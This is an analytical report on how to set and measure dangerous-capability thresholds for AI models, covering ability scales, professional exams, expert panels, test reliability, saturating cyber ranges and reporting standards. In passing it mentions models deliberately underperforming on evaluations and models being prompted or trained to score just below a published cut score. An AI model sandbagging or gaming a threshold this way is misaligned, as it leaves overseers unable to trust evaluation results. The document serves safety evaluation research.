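Early trials showed that the easy and medium questions did little to separate strong models from weak ones, so the finished benchmarks contain only hard questions at "apply" and above. That is a sensible way to make a demanding test, but evaluators can't use it to confirm that higher Bloom levels are harder for AI models. The designers assumed that order, so the system never writes a hard recall question or an easy analysis question.

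The difficulty labels were not very reliable either. The finished questions were all intended to be hard, but two experts who inspected samples found that some were easy. Few of the questions had errors, with 3% in the random sample for machine learning and none in the samples for finance.

### What the scales would add to a threshold

ADeLe would let a panel rate a dangerous task and a model on the same scales. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low. A developer could monitor that ability in later models and test again when it approached 4.

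Role-based thresholds could use the same approach. ADeLe builds on an earlier project that took tasks from worker surveys and occupational databases and recorded which of 14 abilities each task required, but not the level required. A panel could add levels for the tasks of an entry-level AI researcher, which would define "entry-level" more precisely than a job title does.

The panel would still have to choose how often a model must succeed to count as dangerous. An ability score marks the demand level at which a model succeeds half the time, but a much lower success rate may be enough for a dangerous task. Under the simple curve in the supplement (the item response formula with a discrimination of 1), a model with an ability of 3 would succeed at a level-5 demand about 12% of the time. If attackers would accept one success in ten, as in the infrastructure example from *What Makes an Evaluation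 Useful?*, a model would become dangerous while its ability was still about 2.2 levels below the demand. The real curves are steeper on some scales and flatter on others, so a developer would have to calculate this margin for each scale.

The scales could also expose problems in existing tests. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam described as a test of logical reasoning also required considerable ability on most of the other scales, so a low score could have several causes. Some tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. A developer could use the scales to check whether a biology benchmark has enough questions near the level described in the developer's threshold.

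The EU's AI Act, which Zhou and colleagues cite, defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of tasks, without specifying how hard the tasks must be. A regulator could address this by requiring a minimum level on a certain number of scales. Levels based on how many people could do the same task would be fairly easy to explain to the public, but the regulator would first need to try the questions on a large sample of people. The work on ADeLe did not include such a trial.

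### Whether general scales can capture specialist danger

ADeLe has one scale for all of natural science, including astronomy, ecology and every branch of biology. Zhou and colleagues chose broad areas because there are endless specialities, but a dangerous task may depend on just one of them. A model could score high on this scale because it is excellent at physics, or score moderately despite great skill in one part of microbiology.

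A model's skill can be uneven within a single field. On the machine-learning benchmark built by Islam and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly answered every question on transformers (the design behind most language models) but only 58% of those on backpropagation, the standard method for training them. All the questions were meant to have the same difficulty and cover the same four Bloom levels. Some topics had only about 20 questions, so part of the difference is probably chance. Even so, a developer who knew only that a model could "analyse" hard problems in machine learning would know little about its skill in a particular topic.

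The scale also has too few levels at the top. In the 2025 results, the best models, which are now old, already succeeded on many level-5 questions and scored above 5 on some abilities. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to world-leading specialists, who are far rarer than one person in 100,000, so the scale can't distinguish them from less skilled people who also reach level 5. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide level 5 into levels from 5 to 10. It would need raters who could tell a level-7 question from a level-9 one, and there may be very few of them in a dangerous field.

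ADeLe also omits some of the skills that matter most. It covers only text, and its benchmarks consist of short-answer questions that an AI model can mark. Few of them require a model to act over many steps and adapt to what happens, as it would when breaking into a network, and none test laboratory technique. A high ADeLe profile would be good evidence that a model has much of the knowledge and reasoning an attack requires, but a low one couldn't rule out that the model would cross a threshold when working with tools or a skilled person.

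Adapting the method is easier than extending the existing scales. A panel could write a rubric for one competency, such as avoiding detection inside a network, with levels from 0 to 5 and example tasks at each. Practitioners could check the levels by attempting the tasks, and their success rates would replace the tenfold rule of thumb. The developer could then use the general scales, which are cheap to run, to decide when a new model needs the specialist test.

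*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach from capabilities to propensities, using the ADeLe rubrics in work on measuring what models tend to do. One of ADeLe's secondary authors, who acknowledges that he is probably biased, argues in the forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations* that such an extension could help evaluate alignment and control. It would be most relevant to thresholds for sabotage, where a model's inclination to cause harm matters as well as its skill.

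## Whether human professional tests and expert judges can rate an AI

Writing and checking a new rubric for every dangerous field would take a long time, but professions already have exams for much of the work named in capability thresholds. A developer could give a model one of those exams, or ask experts whether the model would pass it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tried asking experts in 2022 as part of a project to compare AI with human skills. The experts' ratings varied so much that the project came to rely mainly on other evidence.

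### Licensing exams as ready-made tests

In *Abilities and skills*, the psychologist Phillip Ackerman (not the Ackerman who worked on the biothreat benchmark) recommends basing the comparison on exams for licensed jobs. He argues that an intelligence test can help predict who will do well in training but doesn't show whether someone can fix a pipe today. A job exam samples the knowledge and skill directly. During the First World War, psychologists used "trade tests" to find people who could already work as mechanics, cooks or barbers, and the most successful tests had candidates do the work.

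Some licensing exams still do this. New York's exam for barbers covers 14 areas of work, including haircutting, which runs from combing the hair to preparing it for the finish. Ackerman, like Miller, separates knowing a procedure from performing it. Writing out a Beethoven sonata from memory shows factual knowledge, but only playing it would show skill.

He suggests finding the jobs whose exams have both written and practical parts, then having experts sort the jobs or their tasks by the skills they require. A statistical method would group similar ones, and evaluators would adapt exams from each group. A small set of exams could then represent a wide range of work.

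Ackerman also warns that most of these exams test only for minimum competence, so they can't show which of two candidates who pass is better. Often no one wants that comparison. American airline pilots, for example, have to requalify regularly, but union agreements require that everything except the pass or fail result be deleted. Such an exam could help show whether a model matches a newly qualified practitioner, but it would be nearly useless for Anthropic's threshold on novel weapons, which refers to world-leading specialists.

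The critical incident technique could help with higher levels. Its users collect accounts of situations where very good or very bad work made an unusually large difference, and turn them into test scenarios. For a security tester, one such situation might be when a defender is about to notice an intrusion. A job task analysis that counts everyday duties would give these situations little weight.

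Exams have two other gaps that are harder to fill. Practitioners rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they can't put into words, and Ackerman says nobody can yet test how much of it a person has. Exams also leave out skills that nearly every adult has. For example, no examiner checks whether a trainee waiter can pick up plates of different shapes, although this may be harder for a robot than anything in the written exam. Passing the exam would therefore not show that a machine can do the whole job.

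### Two trials in 2022

Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes an OECD exercise from July 2022, in which 12 computer scientists rated whether AI could carry out 13 tasks from German and American exams for six occupations, including nursing, hairdressing and metalwork. One task was to move a paralysed patient. Nobody ran an AI system on the tasks. The experts gave their confidence in steps of 25 points, from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100%, and met online a week later to discuss the results.

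The project treated 0% and 25% as "no" and 75% and 100% as "yes", and counted a task as settled if at least seven of the 12 experts were on the same side. By this rule, the experts agreed that AI could do four of the tasks and could not do five, and they were divided on the remaining four.

Seven out of 12 is a very lenient standard. If 12 people answered yes or no by tossing coins, at least seven would give the same answer 77% of the time, enough to settle about ten of the 13 tasks. The experts could also answer "maybe" or "don't know", so chance would have produced less agreement. But the coin-tossing test that Ayre and Scally applied to "essential" votes requires ten votes from a panel of 12. Some of the agreement was clearly not due to chance, since average confidence ranged from 10% for one task to 92% for another.

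The experts also differed in overall optimism. One averaged 73% confidence across the 13 tasks, while Hernández-Orallo, the researcher who prefers abilities to skills, averaged 30%. The other ten averaged between 40% and 60%. A small panel's verdict could therefore depend a good deal on who was on it.

Much of the disagreement arose because the experts had to make their own assumptions. One task was to create a 3D model of a part, but the description didn't say whether the part belonged to a cup or a car. Some experts pictured a general-purpose robot, and others pictured a machine built for the job, perhaps at a cost no employer would pay. Few of them knew much about hairdressing or metalwork. The four robotics specialists were more confident than the rest, but four people are too few to show that their field was the reason.

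Short descriptions may also have made tasks look easy. Average confidence was 35% for a manicure, which had a brief description, and 19% for chemically waving hair, which had a detailed one. The manicure may simply be easier. Still, a panel judging dangerous tasks could be misled in the same way, especially if the organisers left out details for security reasons.

In September, the OECD tried to solve these problems by asking about capabilities instead of whole tasks. It kept nine of the 13 tasks and chose the most relevant capabilities for each from a list of 18 by the consultancy McKinsey. For each capability, the experts rated the level AI had reached and the level a person would need for the task. A task's score was the share of its capabilities in which AI had reached the level needed.

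The new method confused the experts. Most found the categories vague, and the three levels were hard to apply. For instance, the examples for the lowest level of "social and emotional sensing" were detecting objects and temperature, the same as for ordinary sensory perception. The top level was often described only as "high human-like" performance. Many experts answered "don't know", and some said they expected more social skill from a human worker than from a machine doing the same job. The results matched those from July for some tasks and moved in a different direction for others.

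The experts had liked that the July survey broke each task into concrete steps and asked which ones AI could do alone. This is relevant to drafting competency documents for AI, because specific steps seem to help judges more than general abilities do, at least when the abilities have no clear examples attached. Kalamova reports that the project next planned to try O*NET, an American database of occupations that gives a sample task for each level of a skill.

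The ratings are now outdated. Both surveys were done before ChatGPT was released, and the experts thought that communicating with patients and presenting novel ideas were among the hardest tasks for AI.

### Agreement in discussion but not in numbers

The same trouble arose with school and adult education tests. Baret, Révai and colleagues reviewed the project's methods, including several studies in which experts rated AI on these tests. Most of the studies used a modified Delphi process, in which experts completed a survey, attended a meeting and could then revise their ratings, but no expert did. Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, was generally low, yet in the meetings the experts often turned out to hold similar views about what AI could do.

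In a 2021 numeracy study, according to Staneva in *Overview*, some experts rated a single system that had to handle every type of question, while others imagined a separate system for each type. Two experts with the same beliefs about AI could therefore give quite different ratings.

The instructions were meant to prevent this. Experts were asked to imagine a development team with a year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test, but some thought the sum unrealistic. A panel judging whether a model could help an attacker would need similar instructions on the attacker's money, time, tools and number of attempts. Without them, the organisers couldn't tell whether the panel disagreed about the model or about the attacker.

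Recruiting more experts was also difficult. For one large survey, the project contacted about 170 experienced researchers, offering some of them €800, and 18 completed it. Fifteen graduate students also completed it. Researchers in industry were often reluctant to take part because of business secrecy, and secrecy would be a bigger obstacle in weapons research.

Baret and colleagues conclude that the project could not get adequate agreement on numerical ratings, even where experts agreed in words. It therefore turned to the results of running AI systems on tests, and kept experts to interpret those results and fill gaps. An AI developer can do the same, and because it has a particular model to test, experts could watch that model attempt a task instead of imagining what some system might do. They would still have to use their judgement about real attacks, which nobody can run as a test.

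### The OECD's capability indicators

The project's main product so far is a set of indicators published in 2025. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* reports that about 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop them, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. Their nine scales cover language, vision, memory and learning, creativity, problem solving, critical thinking, social interaction, object handling and robot intelligence.

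Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. Experts estimate the level when no suitable test exists. The ratings date from November 2024, so they are far out of date. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026.

These scales describe broad abilities, whereas Ackerman had recommended comparing people and machines on specific tasks. The OECD chose broad abilities because a modern economy has thousands of tasks, too many for a minister to follow. That reason hardly applies to a developer setting a capability threshold, who has far fewer tasks to worry about.

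The rating rule would also be wrong for a threshold. AI gets the highest level at which its performance is "robust and reliable", so a system that managed level 4 work only occasionally would not count as level 4. That caution is sensible for a school system deciding what to teach, but occasional success at a dangerous skill may be enough to cause harm. The ratings also describe the state of the art across many systems, so there may be no single model with every ability that a level implies.

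### Whether a human exam keeps its meaning

An examiner who passes a learner driver after a test on a few roads in one town expects them to cope in other towns as well. This expectation is usually right because people who have the skills that the test samples tend to have the skills it leaves out. If those skills do not go together in an AI, the same score supports a much narrower conclusion.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, make this objection in the language of psychometrics. They start from a standard model of how a test item reflects a hidden trait:

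X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on the item and ξ (xi) is the trait, such as skill at calculating doses. The loading λ is how strongly the score depends on the trait, α is a baseline, and ε is random noise. A test has *measurement invariance* if people with the same amount of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check this by estimating the loadings and baselines separately for each group and comparing them.

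Suppose that for pharmacy students, the average score on a set of questions is 20 + 10ξ, where ξ is skill. A student who scores 70 would then have a skill of about 5. If models had memorised much of the textbook, their average score might be 60 + 5ξ, and a model that scored 70 would have a skill of only 2. An examiner who used the students' formula would badly overestimate the model's skill.

The best evidence that this happens comes from personality tests. Earlier work by Sühr found that some chatbots tend to choose the same option for a statement and its opposite. Suppose a model answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The second answer is scored in reverse, so it counts as 2, and the model's average is 3. Human averages in one large sample were between 2.89 and 3.66, so the model's score looks like an ordinary person's even though its answers contradict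 each other.

Professional exams are less open to this problem because their answers are right or wrong, but there is also less evidence about them. Sühr and colleagues point out that AI's results on the American bar exam got wide media attention, and that a judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up. People who write exams for humans have little reason to test for this fault. The case doesn't show that the lawyers trusted the system because of its exam results.

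Hernández-Orallo made a similar argument in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* (2021). Taxonomies of human abilities group skills that occur together in people, so two skills that work in quite different ways may count as one ability. AI systems built to solve IQ puzzles had done well on them but could do nothing else. He also objected that claims that AI could solve two problems typically referred to two separate systems. That objection is now dated, because a single current model can attempt almost any exam.

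His point about correlated skills has held up better. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. A person who could program that well could almost certainly count loops. The models also tended to solve different puzzles, so a test designer couldn't assume that the same puzzles are hard for every model. Newer models may do better, but the results show that a model can be strong at one skill and very weak at another.

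Human tests could lead a dangerous-capability evaluation to rate a model too high or too low. A high exam score might overstate what the model can do in practice. If the model fails a basic task, testers might skip the advanced ones, as they reasonably could with a student, but a model that can't count loops may still be excellent at finding flaws in software.

### Testing the task itself

Evaluators can avoid much of this dispute by testing the dangerous task directly. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network has shown that capability, whether or not it is intelligent in the human sense. Kalamova adds that people are trained in the reasoning their jobs require, so it makes sense to compare them with AI systems trained in the same reasoning.

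Sühr and colleagues would probably accept most of this. They object to treating a score as measuring a human trait, but they agree that benchmarks are useful for ranking models. When other researchers made new versions of two well-known image tests, the models' scores changed but their order stayed roughly the same. Sühr and colleagues think such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, so a comparison between a model and a group of people on one task may not hold on another.

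Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two models that lead its general index of capabilities. The direct test therefore showed that a high place on the index didn't mean a model could do an employee's work.

A direct test still requires some generalisation, such as from the networks in the test to other networks, but much less than generalising from a written exam to a whole profession. Evaluators can make this generalisation safer by varying the tasks and reporting results for each kind separately. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a popular benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. An improvement of ten percentage points in law would add about 176 correct answers, while the same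 improvement in chemistry would add only about 30. An overall average could therefore hide a large change in chemistry, the subject that matters for chemical weapons.

Directly testing the task works better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, where evaluators have to use proxies such as written exams. Students who do well in a biology exam have usually spent time in a laboratory, because their courses require it. A model has been trained on textbooks but has done no laboratory work, so its mark isn't evidence of practical skill in the way a student's is. The exam would be a more trustworthy proxy if uplift trials showed that novices did better with higher-scoring models.

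### Best performance and consistent performance

A licensing board needs to know how well someone will usually work, because a pharmacist who calculates the right dose only nine times out of ten is not safe to practise. A dangerous-capability evaluation has to measure what a model can do at its best, because an attacker may be able to try again after a failure. A model could therefore be too unreliable for a profession and still reach a dangerous-capability threshold.

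If a model succeeds on a single try with probability p, and its tries are independent, then over k tries:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

With four tries, the two measures can differ enormously:

| Success on a single try | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Over 99.9% | 89% |
| 70% | 99% | 24% |
| 30% | 76% | 0.8% |
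| 10% | 34% | 0.01% |

A model that succeeds 30% of the time would look hopeless to a licensing board, but an attacker with four tries would probably succeed.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in real models. The benchmark, from Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions are grouped into families of four close variants. The researchers tested 18 models and scored them on single tries, on whether they ever succeeded over repeated tries, and on whether they were right every time on all the variants in a family.

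The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. With repeated tries, they reached 100% when one correct answer was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time. The gap was much wider for some cheaper models. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all scored at least 98.5% when one correct answer was enough, but the lowest score for being right every time was 18.6%.

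Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so the results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Most of the tested models' errors (73%) were in visual perception. The questions are also harmless, and the models had no tools. But the comparison shows that a consistency score can reveal little about a model's best performance. An evaluator who saw only the 18.6% might conclude that the model lacked skills it had.

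Retries help attackers only if failures set them back little and success is easy to recognise. Someone attacking a computer system can often see at once whether an attempt has worked. A novice with four different answers to a laboratory question may not know which is right, and testing each one could take weeks. For that user, performance on a single try is a better measure of the real risk. A panel setting a cut score should therefore decide how many tries the attacker in the threat model would get, and whether the attacker could tell a good answer from a bad one.

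Consistency matters more when a model works alone for a long time. If a task has 50 steps and the model can't correct its mistakes, a 97% success rate per step gives it a 22% chance of finishing, and a 99% rate gives it a 61% chance. The OECD's experts raised the same problem with robots, whose small errors build up over a long task. A modest gain in reliability could therefore take a model over a threshold for unaided attacks even if it learned no new skill.

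### Tools, preparation and leaked questions

Exam boards give every candidate the same conditions to make the exam fair. Ackerman asked what fair conditions would be for a machine, which might have access to databases and other software, and found no easy answer. Testers in a dangerous-capability evaluation should give the model whatever tools an attacker could plausibly obtain or build, since the evaluation doesn't have to be fair to the model.

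A model's score can depend heavily on the tools used to test it. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two results for one OpenAI model on a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. If a panel had set a cut score of 80%, the model would have been well below it with the standard harness and well above it with OpenAI's.

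The lower score is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same harness. The higher score is closer to what is needed for setting a threshold, but a harness designed around one benchmark may do little for other tasks. Testers should therefore check that the improvement carries over to tasks the harness's designers hadn't seen.

Preparation matters as well as tools. A human candidate has usually studied past papers and knows what the examiners want, but a model may never have seen the format. Testers can train it on similar tasks before the test, which Sühr and colleagues mention as a way to make comparisons between models fairer. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this would also reduce the risk that a capable model fails because it misunderstood the instructions. Better tools and preparation would not necessarily prevent a model from underperforming deliberately.

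A score can also be too high, most obviously when the questions were in the model's training data. Human exams are especially prone to this because publishers sell practice questions and candidates discuss the real ones online. Hernández-Orallo describes a related problem in which developers build systems to do well on a particular test. In 2016, no AI system came close to passing a science exam for nine- and ten-year-olds. Three years later some did well, but small changes to the questions could still make them fail.

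Test designers can make leaks less likely. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and released only about a fifth of them. The Animal-AI Olympics gave developers an environment for training their systems and revealed the test tasks only afterwards. Both approaches would suit dangerous-capability evaluations, whose designers already have reasons to keep the questions secret.

A test score can still be informative when the question has leaked. An examiner learns nothing about the rest of a student's knowledge from a memorised answer, but if a model has memorised how to carry out an attack, an attacker can use that answer whether or not the model understands it. Testers can check for memorisation by changing the details of the task. A model that still succeeds probably has the general skill. If it succeeds only on the original version, its ability is much narrower, but the developer may still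 need to block that answer.

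## Who would write the document and how often it would need revising

Leaked questions can make a test for AI less informative, and a test stops being informative once the best models solve all of it. In cybersecurity, tests now reach that point within months, far faster than professions usually revise their exams.

### How quickly tests wear out

ASPPB repeats the job task analysis for the psychology licensing exam only every seven to ten years, but it changes the questions more often. It assembles new versions of the exam twice a year, and experts review the question bank about every two years. Each version includes some new questions that don't count towards the candidate's score. After about two years, ASPPB retires the version, analyses the answers and keeps the new questions that worked well, so it usually takes at least two years before a new question counts.

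The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had much less time. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It could not complete a second range, which simulates industrial equipment. A newer version soon completed both.

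AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would stop distinguishing between the strongest models. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

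The test had some limits. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Twelve successes out of 12 are good evidence that a model's true success rate is above about 78% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The two successful models differed more clearly in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators who record only whether a model succeeded will miss these differences once models reliably solve a range.

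### Which parts of the document age

A competency document for AI would not need to change all at once. A reasonable schedule might look like this:

| Part | What makes it out of date | When to revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Models solve them all, or the answers leak | Before each major model release |
| Tools and settings for testing | Attackers can get better ones | Before each major model release |
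| Cut score | The items or their format change | Whenever the items change |
| Skills that attackers lack | Other technology supplies them | Every year, or after new intelligence |
| Skills that the harmful act requires | Someone finds a new route | Every few years, or after an unexpected success |

Test items go out of date fastest. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that publicly described biology benchmarks "saturate rapidly", meaning that models soon score too high to be told apart. Harder items may not fix this for long. A strong model can also do things that a fixed set of items doesn't cover. SecurityWeek reports that when OpenAI tested Astra on recently disclosed software flaws, the model found two previously unknown ones on its own.

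Test conditions also become outdated. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a plan for an international group of biology evaluators, notes that changing a model's reasoning effort from "high" to "max" can affect its score. Evaluators don't always report this setting. Evaluators who keep using last year's tools and settings could underestimate what an attacker can now get from the same model.

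A cut score depends on the items and even on their format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test that OpenAI ran on its o1 and o3 models. Both scored 59% when each question had a single correct option. When the test's designers later required the models to select every correct option, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Both models would have been above a 50% cut score on the first version and below it on the second.

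Examiners could reduce this problem by adding new, unscored items to their current tests, as ASPPB does, to find out how hard the new items are. Because there are so few models to test, examiners would also need human experts to answer both the old and new items.

The list of required skills should last much longer. On Zero Energy, the two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. A list of what models had done by April would have missed these skills. Irregular's April 2025 taxonomy already included developing tools, presumably because human attackers do it. This is only one example, but it suggests drafters should start from what the attack requires rather than what current models can do.

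Even the list of skills can change. If automated laboratories became cheap, for instance, an attacker might need less hands-on skill. A panel could probably manage a full Delphi study every few years, but not for every new model. Drafters should therefore reserve Delphi studies for revising the list and let a smaller group replace the items.

### Possible authors

AI developers know their models best and employ many of the people who could describe AI research work, but they also have the clearest conflict of interest. A developer that writes the list and sets the cut score decides when it must add costly safeguards, so it has a reason to set that score high. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) adds that outside evaluators can have a similar conflict if they depend on developers for work.

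Outside evaluators also have trouble getting access to models. Open Philanthropy, a funder, warned in an early 2025 call for proposals that tighter security would make this worse. But access matters less for writing a competency list than for running a test, because a panel can work out what an attack requires without using any particular model.

A government institute is more independent of the companies and can use classified information. Thurnherr and colleagues think this approach suits sensitive subjects, but they warn that it is expensive and does little to help other evaluators develop. They also caution against exaggerating the need for security clearances. Many biological tests cover skills that are not secret, such as working out why a laboratory method failed.

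An institute can bring in expertise it lacks. AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. A competency document could be produced in the same way, with contractors and academics drafting the list and officials with clearances checking whether it missed a route known only from classified sources. The institute would still not be independent of its government, which might be reluctant to describe skills its own agencies use.

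A standards body could give the document more authority than a single company or institute could. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has been drafting a general standard for testing AI, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. The forum has acknowledged that technical standards for frontier capability evaluations do not yet exist, which makes results from different assessors hard to compare. Standards bodies usually need broad agreement before they change anything, so they are better suited to setting rules for how a panel votes or documents a cut score than to keeping test items current.

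The other candidate is a consortium that includes both developers and outside evaluators, which Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. It would decide which evaluations mattered most, assign them and accredit the organisations that ran them. They worried that evaluators were too few and too similar, that some lacked independence, and that evaluators had difficulty sharing what they learned. Their list of outside evaluators in September 2023, which they did not present as complete, had only six organisations.

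The main attraction of a competency document is that a broader panel could write it, so one company's assumptions about attackers would carry less weight. Including developers would bring in both their knowledge and their conflict of interest. One solution would be to let them comment on the draft but not vote on the cut score.

### What now exists

No organisation appears to do everything that Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed, but several do parts of it. Governments formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and its members now include nine countries and the European Union. It has since shifted its focus to the science of measurement and renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026). In July 2026 it completed its first best-practice document, aimed at outside evaluators.

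Some evaluators have also organised themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, is a member and helped write the forum's AEF-1 standard. The standard covers access to models, conflicts of interest and control over the analysis, among other things. SecureBio accepts payment from companies for some assessments, but never on terms that depend on the result.

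The group that NTI described in August 2026 comes closest to drafting a competency list. Its participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. They plan to compare existing taxonomies and match the abilities that evaluations test to published threat models. They will also distinguish cases where AI helps someone with little expertise from cases where it extends what a capable person can do. The group won't certify models or endorse companies' safety frameworks.

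It also plans an exercise in which participants use the same finding to decide on safeguards and release. If they disagree, the organisers will try to find out whether the disagreement comes from the evidence, the threat model or the organisation's own threshold. The exercise would be a useful counterpart to the Malaysian experiment in which two panels of dental lecturers set very different cut scores for the same questions.

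None of these groups appears to have published a list of dangerous skills with levels and a cut score. The NTI group could probably draft the public part for biology, but it would need a government institute to write the restricted part.

### What to publish

A profession publishes its list so that schools can teach from it and outsiders can find mistakes. But an attacker could use a detailed list of the skills for causing mass harm to decide what to learn and in what order. Ackerman and colleagues restrict their list of biological tasks for this reason. A published list might also end up in training data, where it could raise a model's test scores or even help the model learn the skills. According to the AI Security Institute, the government network's members and guests left open how much evaluators should share.

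Drafters could publish the document in tiers:

| Who can see it | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Subjects, broad competencies and levels; how the panel was chosen and how it voted; an example item without its sensitive details |
| Vetted evaluators and officials | Detailed tasks, the skills that attackers lack, and most of the test items |
| Only the organisation that runs the test | A reserve of items and their answers |

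The skills that attackers lack belong in the restricted tier even when each is harmless alone, because together they show where attacks tend to fail.

SecureBio already handles test items in a similar way. It shares some tasks with collaborators but keeps a reserve that no outside organisation sees. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the reserve, the shared ones may have leaked. SecureBio also adds distinctive text, called canary strings, to its tests to make leaked copies easier to find. Developers receive only summary scores, so they can't train a model to do better on particular tasks. They can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information from a public report, but they can't have it remove unfavourable results.

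It is less clear whether to publish the cut score before the test. Outsiders can't hold a developer to a number they haven't seen. But Thurnherr and colleagues note that people can prompt or train models to aim for a specific score, so publishing the cut would make it easier to get a model to score just below it. A developer could register the cut with an independent organisation before the test and publish it afterwards, since the next set of items would need a new cut anyway.

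Secrecy also limits comparisons between organisations. The NTI group will discuss only information that is already public, so it can't check whether two organisations' private items test the same skill.

### The STREAM reporting standard

The CONFERD-HP checklist covers reporting how a competency list was made. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer similar criteria for reporting AI tests related to chemical and biological weapons. They drafted 28 criteria and revised them after comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and none otherwise.

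One criterion covers which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether the evaluators chose those scores before the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical multiple-choice test on which human novices score 60%. A model that scored below 60% would almost certainly lack expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting, because the test is easier than the real work. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model had the skill.

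Evaluators can satisfy the standard without publishing dangerous details by blacking out parts of an example question, or by showing sensitive material to an independent body that confirms it in the report. A full score means only that readers have enough information to judge the test, so a badly designed test could still earn one.

The first version also covers only benchmarks, not uplift trials or exercises in which experts try to misuse a model. In the reports Epoch AI reviewed, benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological evaluations but only about 40% of Anthropic's.

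Reed and colleagues, who all helped write the standard, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were not met by any. For example, no report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a description of the results that would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong.

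The omissions could change how a reader understood the results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the others. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

All three reports came out before the standard did, so they can't show whether developers follow it. There appear to be no published STREAM scores for later reports, but some include the kind of detail the standard covers. In one, SecureBio states which of two pre-release versions it tested, the reasoning setting it used and the format of the questions.

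Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies disclosed about their tests, but it doesn't use STREAM's criteria. It records that Anthropic focused on biological risks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran no evaluations for chemical risks. Applying STREAM would not reveal a gap like that, because its criteria mostly cover the individual evaluations a report contains. A reader with a public list of competencies could see which competencies had no test.
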